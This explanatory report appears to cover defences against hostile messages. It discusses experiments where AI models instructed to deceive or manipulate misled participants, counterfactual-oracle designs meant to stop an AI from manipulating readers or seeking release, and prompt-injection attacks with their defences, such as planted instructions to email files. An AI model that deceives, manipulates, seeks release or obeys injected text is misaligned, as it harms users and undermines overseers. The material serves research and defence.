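If the number of claims matters so much, a hostile source might persuade readers by producing many plausible statements. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate in fact-checking when it was instructed to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones.

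That would make falsehood a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. The researchers tested this by telling a model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. People also seem bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

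Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments can't show how often a persuader leads people into error. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026) paid participants for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. A chat partner, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and for the wrong answer on the rest.

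| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when the partner argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the deceptive AI removed roughly three quarters of people's advantage over guessing. A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions found a similar fall, from 75.3% to 57.8%.

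Truth had no reliable advantage in experiments on conspiracy theories either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in such theories. Participants the AI had misled trusted AI more than correctly informed participants did. Later corrections reversed the damage, but somebody has to know the truth to correct a falsehood, and with the cancer message the source may be the only one who knows it.

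*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which researchers at Google DeepMind tested the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering people towards a risky investment fund. They told one version to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. They told another to pursue the goal but not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

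In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version without that instruction. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. The instruction did increase persuasion on some measures, such as how many people switched their preference between two food supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion and attacks on an out-group with more, but these correlations don't establish cause, and the model may have turned to fear when people resisted. A screen for manipulative language would still have passed most replies from the version without the instruction, even though it changed people's views on policy about as effectively.

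### From opinions to actions

Participants give up nothing when they change a rating, whereas a harmful message usually has to make somebody do something. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, a conversation with a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more.

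The DeepMind results are more mixed. The AI made people more willing to stake a small bonus on an investment plan than the cards did. On policy, it won more petition signatures but did not significantly increase donations. On health, it had no significant effect on what people did, although the cards in that study were unusually persuasive and so harder to beat.

Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller step than building an unknown device, and the donors were also supporting a cause that most people approve of. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so experiments of this kind are unlikely ever to measure directly how often a source can talk people into a disaster.

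### Readers who expect manipulation

Unlike these volunteers, people who open an alien message or question a suspect AI system would know that the source might be hostile. They would also have more at stake than a pound, and many would have relevant training. This should make them harder to persuade, but expertise may help less than one would hope. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures measure only the AI's lead, not its total effect, but they give little reason to think that knowing a subject makes people immune. A scientist studying the cancer message would also face a long series of technical claims, the kind of text that persuaded best.

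A hostile source also has advantages that the experiments left out. It could talk for months instead of 14 minutes, and ask for a series of small favours instead of one large one. It might need to convince only one person, and some people are easier to persuade than others. In the quiz, some participants took Claude's side on all ten questions and others on only one. Part of that spread is luck, because ten questions is a small sample, but a public message would reach the most persuadable people as well as the average ones.

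Some evidence suggests that people learn to resist. On the first quiz question, participants followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human, and the lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once participants had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Similar experiences with human partners made no difference. This protection works only if the reader already knows some of the answers. Claude had to lie on randomly chosen questions, but a source that chose when to lie could limit its lies to questions where nobody could catch it.

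Warnings give modest protection. In one analysis in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who received a short warning changed their political attitudes by 1.8 points less than those who didn't. In another comparison, the reduction was 3.2 points for a general warning and 3.5 for a specific one, but the margins of error ran from about zero to almost seven. Other experiments have found shifts of ten points or more, and a rough comparison suggests that such a warning would leave most of an effect that size in place. Liu and colleagues also told their participants that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, but the deceptive model still misled them.

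Training might do more to protect readers. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people who meet a weakened form of an argument build up resistance to the full version, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to AI and cites a 2010 review by Banas and Rains, which found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. In one field experiment, researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and emotional language. It is doubtful that such lessons would help as much against a capable AI system, which persuades mainly by piling up factual claims. Readers would need to practice identifying which claims they had checked and giving no weight to the rest.

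Delay looks more promising, although none of these researchers tested it as a safeguard. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Making readers wait months after last reading a message before acting on it would remove much of the influence measured in these experiments. The rule would do less against a source that could keep sending messages. It would also be painful to follow with the cancer letter, which urges its readers to hurry.

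Requiring several colleagues to agree may also help. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of his game in which a whole committee has to agree to the release, but he left it to others to try. If an argument had a 48% chance of winning over each member, the rate at which the AI converted opponents of a policy, and five members decided independently, it would win over all five only about 2.5% of the time. Real colleagues share the same training and talk to one another, so an argument that convinces one of them is more likely to convince the rest, and the first person convinced can repeat it to others who trust them. The large persuasion experiments paired one person with one persuader, so we can't tell from them how much of the committee's advantage would remain when its members influence each other.

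## Can anything be learned from a source that wants to mislead?

The volunteers in the persuasion experiments were ordinary people with a few minutes to think. Economists and statisticians have studied an idealized reader who always draws the right conclusion from the evidence they receive. Their results help distinguish the harm a source can do to any reader from the harm it can do only to one who makes mistakes.

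### The ideal reader

The ideal reader knows how likely the source is to send each message in each situation. The reader therefore knows how often the source lies, but not necessarily whether a particular message is true. After reading a message, the reader uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of each situation, based on how likely the source is to send that message in that situation, and then takes the action with the best average result.

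Such a reader can't expect to lose by reading. The reader can still do anything they would have done without the message, so they change course only when the message makes another action look better. Because their probabilities are correct, that action is better on average. The statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he counted one kind of evidence as more informative than another if a decision-maker can do at least as well with the first in every problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is true exactly when someone could produce the second kind by adding random noise to the first. Refusing to read a message amounts to replacing it entirely with noise, so it can't be better on average than reading it.

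Suppose the molecule in the cancer message is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Making a safe one gains 1 unit, making a harmful one loses 3, and refusing gains or loses nothing. An honest source recommends the molecule only if it is safe, and a hostile source only if it is harmful. After a recommendation, the chance that the molecule is safe equals the chance that the source is honest, so the ideal reader accepts only if that chance is above 75%. A recommendation comes half the time, so if the chance of honesty is 90%, reading gains 0.3 units on average. If it is 50%, the ideal reader refuses and loses nothing, but a reader who mistakes it for 90% accepts and loses 0.5 units on average.

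That last reader was wrong about the source. A message can also do harm through a flaw in the reader's reasoning, such as a tendency to be swayed by a long list of claims, or through a flaw in the reader's software. In both cases the message acts on the reader directly instead of serving as evidence. Harm can also come from other people, such as a rival laboratory that misuses the same message, or a blackmailer who carries out a threat only against people known to have received it. If none of this happens, a hostile message is harmless on average, though a particular reader may still be unlucky. Nobody on Earth knows how an alien civilisation chooses its messages, so a real reader can easily be wrong about the source.

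### A source with slightly different aims

The hostile source in this example was not very clever. A reader who knew it was hostile could do the opposite of what it recommended and learn as much from it as from an honest source. A clever source would foresee this, so we need to know what happens when the source and the reader each anticipate the other.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) answered this question for what economists call cheap talk, in which the source faces no penalty for lying and the reader can't check what it says. Suppose the best dose of the molecule is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the source knows it. The reader's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen dose and the best one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The source's loss is calculated the same way, but from a point 0.05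 above the best dose, perhaps because it cares slightly less than the reader about side effects.

If a source wants the reader to choose a dose 0.05 above the best one, its exact reports won't stay honest. If the reader believed every number, the source would report 0.45 when the best dose was 0.40. A reader who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the source would then exaggerate more. Crawford and Sobel showed that the source can convey only which of several intervals contains the truth. A vague message is more believable because the source can't use it to exaggerate slightly. It can only lie by naming another interval, which may raise the dose by more than it wants.

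Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, derives the intervals for losses of this kind. On learning which interval contains the truth, the reader chooses its midpoint. If the best dose lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the source must be indifferent between their midpoints, or it would lie about values close to the boundary. It is indifferent when its own preferred dose is halfway between them. If the boundaries are *a*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the bias is *b*, this gives

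*a*<sub>i+1</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i−1</sub> + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. Three intervals of lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4 fill the range from 0 to 1 when *x* is about 0.133. The cuts lie at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the reader chooses a dose of about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. Four intervals would not fit, because their total length would exceed 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. However long its letter, the source can tell the reader no more about the dose than it could by choosing one of three words.

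The table gives the limit for other biases. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Source's bias | Most messages the reader can distinguish | Reader's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.289 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.176 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.126 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.057 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.018 |

Much of this error comes from distrust. If a source with a bias of 0.05 set the dose itself, the dose would be only 0.05 too high, but a reader who correctly interprets the same source's messages is typically off by 0.126. The source also does worse, and both would gain if it could commit to telling the truth. This is not a reason to give control to an unknown source, because the calculation assumes that the reader knows the size of the bias.

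The numbers of messages in the table are upper limits. Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk* that there is always another stable outcome, in which the reader ignores everything and the source, knowing this, talks at random. The words have no built-in meaning, and the names of football teams would work as well, so the two sides need a shared understanding of which word stands for which interval. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof and repaired it, but the theorem itself was correct.

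If the source loses exactly what the reader gains, the reader can't expect to learn anything useful from its message. By ignoring the message, the reader can do as well as they would have without it, and a careful source can keep them from doing any better by sending the same message whatever the truth is. A source that always wants the highest possible dose is equally uninformative, because it will send whatever message leads to the highest dose.

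Even a very hostile source may share some of the reader's interests. If it wants people to build a dangerous device, it also wants them to understand the instructions, so it may teach them correct chemistry. The reader can learn the chemistry from the source but, without a certificate to check, can't learn whether the device is safe, because the source wants the reader to be wrong about that.

### When noise helps

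Blackwell's result compares kinds of evidence while the source's behaviour stays the same. But a source can behave differently when it knows its messages may arrive damaged. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that, when the source knows this, a little noise helps the reader at almost every level of bias.

With a bias of 0.25, a clear channel conveys nothing. Suppose instead that the channel replaces one message in ten with a random code word from a very large list. The source can now send the word "maple" when the best dose is above one sixth, and a random word otherwise. A reader who receives "maple" concludes that the dose is above one sixth and chooses 0.583, the midpoint of that range. Any other word may mean that the best dose is low, or that the channel replaced "maple", so the reader chooses 0.25 instead of the 0.083 they would choose if the channel were clear.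 Admitting that the best dose is low therefore lowers the reader's choice by less, and the source no longer gains by lying. The reader's average squared error is a quarter lower than with the clear channel.

This matters for safeguards that deliberately damage a message. If the source's messages stayed the same, these safeguards would only remove useful information for an ideal reader, but they may help if the source expects them and changes its messages in response. The benefit in this example depends on both sides knowing the bias and the amount of noise, so the example gives little practical guidance for reading a message from an unknown civilisation.

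### Misleading with true evidence

In cheap talk models, the source can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts these with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that even a source that can neither lie nor withhold information can steer an ideal reader if it decides what to investigate.

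Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge always acquits. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the result in full. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

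An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, while clearing the other 40. A defendant who is implicated then has a 30/60, or 50%, chance of being guilty. This is just enough for the judge to convict, because the model assumes that the judge convicts when the two verdicts seem equally good. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, knowing that half of them are innocent.

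This is consistent with Blackwell's result. The judge would decide 70 of 100 cases correctly by acquitting everyone. With the prosecutor's evidence, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and acquits 40, again 70 in total. The judge loses nothing by listening, but the prosecutor has designed the evidence so that the judge gains nothing either.

In general, the prosecutor can win a share of cases equal to the starting probability of guilt divided by the certainty the judge requires, here 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could win 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. The prosecutor's best investigation would then implicate about 3 innocent people per 100 defendants, and the judge would decide about 97 cases correctly. A reader can therefore gain by demanding stronger evidence than the decision seems to require. This works only if the source believes the reader will stick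 to that demand, since a judge who is 60% sure would be tempted to convict anyway.

For the cancer message, the source would play the prosecutor by proposing the safety tests. Even if a laboratory ran every test honestly and published every result, the source could have chosen tests that many harmful molecules pass. The laboratory could prevent this by designing its own tests, or limit it by setting a strict pass mark before it sees the source's proposals. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result. If the measurements came from the source itself, they would be cheap talk, because the reader would have only the source's word for them.

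### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far we have taken the source's aims as given and considered how the reader can adapt. The makers of an AI system can instead try to give it aims that leave it no reason to mislead people. An obvious way to do this is to reward it for accurate forecasts.

Forecasters' rewards often use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest estimate earns the best average score. One such rule penalizes forecasters by the square of their error. If a company's profit will be 10 or 20 with equal probability, the average penalty is 25 points for an answer of 15 and 50 points for an answer of 10 or 20. The best answer under this rule is always the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

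The rule works as long as the forecast doesn't change the outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted system that predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. Investors pull out, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives its full reward for accuracy.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives its best score to a dishonest forecast, even when exactly one honest forecast exists. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 0.8 times the chance the oracle announces. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 50%, because 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 50%. If failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, the average squared error of that forecast is 0.25. If the oracle instead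 announces that the bank will certainly fail, the real chance of failure rises to 90% and the average squared error is only 0.10. Announcing that the bank is certainly safe would score equally well. An oracle trying only to score well could therefore cause the bank to fail, because its score improves when the outcome is easier to predict.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

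1. The reader asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event occurs. An automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome, and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer.

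Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer and *E* the event that the answer is erased. The reward is *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *S* is the scoring rule and *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Answers that people read earn no reward, so the oracle should choose the *o* that scores best in the erased cases. Nobody sees *o* in those cases, so it can't influence *F*, and the scoring rule works as intended. The best answer is the expected value of *F* given *E*, which is what the oracle expects *F* to be if nobody reads its answer.

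Making erasures rarer shrinks the average reward but doesn't change which answer is best. An answer that tricked people into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because people read answers only when the reward is zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke could therefore assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would get it released.

They illustrated the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted amount. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased before anyone read it, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It should therefore predict 6 for a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction. When people read this prediction, the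 company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

An oracle rewarded for forecasts that come true after publication would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have been perfectly accurate, and it would have raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle has less influence, but its predictions are less accurate about what happens once people read them. By the experiment's formula, published predictions are too low by 30% of each company's unread profit, and their average squared error levels off at about 19.

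Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true. If a health ministry asks how many people an epidemic will kill, the most useful answer is the number who will die if the ministry receives no warning. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would have an incentive to give warnings that nobody acts on, because preventing the deaths would make its prediction wrong.

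### What the design requires

The automatic judge has to be impossible to manipulate. In an erasure, only the judge reads the answer, and an answer that exploited a flaw in the judge's software could score highly without being accurate. Limiting the answer to a single number gives the oracle little opportunity to do this. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle answer many questions at once, with the scores added together, but each additional kind of answer gives the judge more to process.

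The judge must also be able to find the answer to the question without anyone having read the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Doctors can do this with a treatment they already have, but if the reader asks the oracle to invent a cure, an erasure hides the recipe and nobody can test it. The design therefore suits forecasts much better than inventions, and could not handle most of what makes the cancer message valuable. For inventions, the same paper proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of permitted answers.

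After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer, and that answer could again be self-fulfilling. The same problem would arise if a company ran thousands of copies of one system and erased only one copy's answer. So when an answer is erased, people must go without it, which could be difficult during an epidemic. If erasures are rare, people go without answers less often, but the oracle's training is slower. With one erasure per hundred questions, a thousand training examples would require about a hundred thousand questions.

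The oracle must also be unable to predict erasures. It is rewarded only for erased answers, so its published answers are accurate only because it has to choose each answer before knowing whether people will see it. If it could predict erasures, it could answer accurately only when one was coming and say anything the rest of the time without losing any reward.

Most importantly, the system must pursue the reward it receives. Everitt and colleagues defend this assumption as a useful way to predict the behaviour of trained systems, which tend to act as if they were still seeking the reward from their training. But training may produce aims that nobody intended. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a system trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. If an oracle cares about what happens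 after its shutdown, a reward of zero won't stop it from using its published answers to influence the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof therefore holds however capable the system is, but only if its motive is known.

An alien civilisation does not meet this last condition, because the readers of its messages did not build it, cannot reward it and do not know what it wants.

### Later versions and objections

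Everitt and colleagues restated the counterfactual oracle as a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where they don't, so the answer can't affect the reward by influencing its readers. The diagram makes it easy to check whether a proposed change would bring back the incentive to manipulate.

In Holtman's version, the erasures happen only in the system's planning. The system learns a model of the real world, imagines a version in which its screen stays blank, and gives the answer that would be most accurate there. People never have to go without an answer. But the system must predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and if it never is, the system has no direct examples to learn from. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learned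 as little about the present question as they would have from a blank screen.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete so that one gains what the other loses. If the makers reward a predictor only for beating its rival, it has less reason to make the world easier to predict, because that would help its rival too.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that the counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, and anyone who has read the answer knows that this is not the actual world. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle announced them. An oracle that has to give one accurate number must choose among them, and its choice determines the startup's chance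 of success.

Heitzig would remove this choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed mathematical rule. Whichever part of the set the reader acts on, the resulting chance of success must lie within the full set. The rule selects the smallest set for which this is true. In the startup example, the chance of success without any answer is 40%. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast runs from 10% to 90%. The oracle then cannot choose the founder's future, but she learns very little about it from the wider set.

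Bengio and colleagues try to prevent the system from acquiring aims. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its published answers. The predictor could still forecast those effects. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software that people can inspect would choose between them by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm.

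Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. At any given level of training error, some fraction of all possible predictors would be dangerous. The chance of getting one is at most the largest such fraction multiplied by the greatest factor by which training could increase it. For example, if the fraction were one in a billion and training could make dangerous predictors a thousand times more common, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because sustained deception requires many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them. They give no measured values, so developers would still have to establish both numbers for a real system before they could use the theorem to certify it.

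Their proposal also suggests a way to handle messages from other sources. The training data would record most texts as claims, such as "this source said that the molecule is safe", and the predictor would estimate separately whether the molecule is safe. It would then treat the assurances in the cancer letter as evidence to explain, as the ideal reader does. But Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the training data to mislead the predictor, and they leave defences against prompt injection to future work.

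## Can a computer process the message without being taken over by it?

Unlike the ideal reader, real readers rely on computers, and a computer that the message has taken over will produce whatever conclusions the source wants. Security engineers face this problem whenever a sensitive network has to accept a file from outside. Their methods, which develop the idea behind Carrigan's quarantine, work well for data in simple formats, but programs and ordinary language are much harder to handle.

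### Importing an untrusted file

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes guidance for organisations that expect skilled attackers to target them. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) assumes that these attackers can find or buy flaws that have no fix yet, and can use several in succession. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that the centre recommends a pipeline in which each step adds some confidence in the data. NCSC is now replacing its original pattern for importing data. Glasswall, which sells data-import equipment, sums up the original approach as "transform and verify" in *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*.

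The pipeline often includes a one-way link, or data diode. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70 from two devices that convert electrical signals into light, joined by optical fibre. Electrical tape covers the receiving device's transmitter, so data can travel only one way. Because this barrier is physical, an attacker can't remove it by changing software, whereas an attacker who takes over a firewall can change its rules.

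If the laboratory that studies a message sits at the receiving end of the one-way link, even a payload that takes over every computer in the laboratory can't send anything back through the link. The link also gives the source no feedback, which Leech found attackers badly need. However, the receiving computer can't request a missing piece again. In Story and den Besten's tests, netcat, a basic transfer program, completed only 93.89% of its transfers, so more reliable programs send extra data that the receiver can use to fill gaps.

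A one-way link, such as the one an alien signal already travels over, does not limit what the data do once they arrive. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* advises against relying on a diode (a device that enforces a one-way link) followed by ordinary software meant to make the content safe, because that software may have flaws. For a full import system, NCSC expects hardware to check the structure of the untrusted data.

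Suppose a laboratory wants the measurements from the cancer message. A first computer, which the engineers treat as expendable, unpacks the compressed file and writes a plain table with twelve four-digit numbers on each line. A separate device passes on only the lines that have exactly this form. This device can be a chip that does the checking in its circuits, so it has no software for the payload to take over. The payload may well take over the first computer, but that computer can then send the rest of the laboratory only four-digit numbers, some of which could be false.

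The alternative is to clean the original file, removing the dangerous parts and keeping everything else. This is the closest thing in computer security to decontamination, but engineers trust it less than converting the file. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), rates it as less secure. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* advises against it altogether for critical systems, because attackers can get around the cleaning or even use it to make a harmless file harmful. For example, a filter that deletes the forbidden word RUN wherever it appears turns the meaningless string RRUNUN into RUN. A message's safety usually depends on the whole message, so removing a few suspicious bytes is not enough.

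### Why simple formats are safer

A complicated format can be dangerous even if it contains no programs. Bratus gives the example of a file with one object packed inside another, each with its own stated length. If the stated lengths are 100 bytes for the outer object and 400 for the inner one, a program that sets aside memory only for the outer length will overflow its buffer, as Leech's aliens intended. Two programs may also read the same ambiguous file differently, so a checker could approve one interpretation while the software behind it acts on another.

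Bratus recommends writing a complete, machine-readable description of the format, generating the checking software from it, and rejecting any file that doesn't match. All checks should finish before other software uses the data. NCSC similarly recommends accepting only known good structures and values, and decoding any data packed inside another field so that the checker examines it too.

Programs pose a deeper problem because no checker can always correctly predict whether a program will do harm. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, and the same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the checker predicts it is harmless, and stops if the checker predicts it is harmful. The checker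 would be wrong about this program either way.

A checker can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't prove harmless, but it will then reject some harmless ones too. The checker has to make fewer of these mistakes when the format is simpler. A table of numbers can't do anything by itself, but a TeX document can be a program, as Hippke and Learned pointed out.

Readers can sometimes turn a program into data. If the dose calculator needs only a patient's weight, from 1 to 200 kilograms, and age, from 0 to 110 years, a sealed computer can run it for all 22,200 combinations and write the results into a table. The doses may be wrong, but the program never leaves the sealed computer. This wouldn't work for an artificial mind or an elaborate simulation, because nobody could list every question people might ask it.

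### Biba's integrity rule

Checking the format does little to protect a language model. Plain text is one of the simplest formats, and a sentence telling an AI summariser to describe the molecule as safe is valid plain text. Such injections already exist outside laboratories. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections.

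Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, or use a second model to look for them. Both methods help, but neither is guaranteed to work. Seip and colleagues tried ten difficult attacks on two commercial models. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, each time sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten attacks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, because a model that falls for a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of resisting ten in a row.

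Another approach is to restrict what a system may do after it has read untrusted material. Ken Biba developed such rules for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He considered a system to have integrity if people could trust it to keep behaving as its makers intended. An attacker might change the system directly or feed it bad data, which he compared to a knife attack and poisoned food.

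In one version of the rules, every program and file has an integrity level, and a program that reads a file of lower integrity drops to that file's level. It can no longer alter anything above its new level. Biba disliked this version because, in practice, a program could lose access to files it needed and could recover only by starting again.

The version now known as Biba's rule keeps the levels fixed. As Young states it in *Modeling Integrity*, a program may read only material whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and may write only to material whose integrity is no higher. Information can therefore flow from more trusted places to less trusted ones, but not the other way.

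Biba's report counts running a program as a form of reading, because a computer has to read instructions to follow them. With language models, there is also a danger that anything they read may become an instruction. But applying the rule strictly would stop a trusted system from reading an alien message at all. Importing anything useful therefore requires an exception, and it is hard to decide which exceptions are safe.

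### Two models

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, makes a plan and controls the tools, such as email or a web browser, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the cancer letter contains an instruction to email the laboratory's files to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email.

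This protects the plan but not the information it uses. Suppose the user asks the system to send a reply to the address given in a letter. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address, write the reply and send it. If text in the letter causes the quarantined model to return a different address, the privileged model will follow its plan and send the reply to the wrong person.

CaMeL (2025) addresses this problem by labelling the information. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Whatever the quarantined model extracts becomes a variable in that program, with a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Ordinary software checks the labels before each use of a tool and could, for example, refuse to send a confidential file to an address that came from an untrusted letter. *Open Challenges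 in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard set of tests while completing about as many tasks as comparable systems.

The labels stop a bad value only if somebody has written a rule against using it. A rule that nothing from the message may affect an important action makes many tasks impossible. The system can ask the user to approve each exception, but people who see the same question repeatedly begin to click "yes" without reading it.

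Some designers let the quarantined model return only certain kinds of answer, such as a date or a yes or no. Such an answer can't contain a hidden instruction, but it can still be false. Seip and colleagues warn that a single bit may be enough to steer the privileged model. Suppose the privileged model plans to order the first batch of the drug if the letter reports a successful trial, and otherwise to wait. The source can then trigger the order by reporting success in the letter, even though the quarantined model sends back only "yes".

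### Endorsement in SA-CUA

SA-CUA, which Seip and colleagues built, has a stricter way of letting information through. It operates a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Relying on the screen makes it harder to keep the privileged model away from untrusted text, because a forum post and the forum's own buttons appear in the same picture.

SA-CUA therefore covers the whole screen, then uncovers only the parts that fixed rules identify as trusted. Another model proposes these rules from the structure of the page, with its text removed. On 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA never uncovered untrusted free text, but it left 62% to 77% of the trusted elements covered, depending on which model proposed the rules. An earlier method, which showed everything except what it judged untrusted, let through 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text on web pages.

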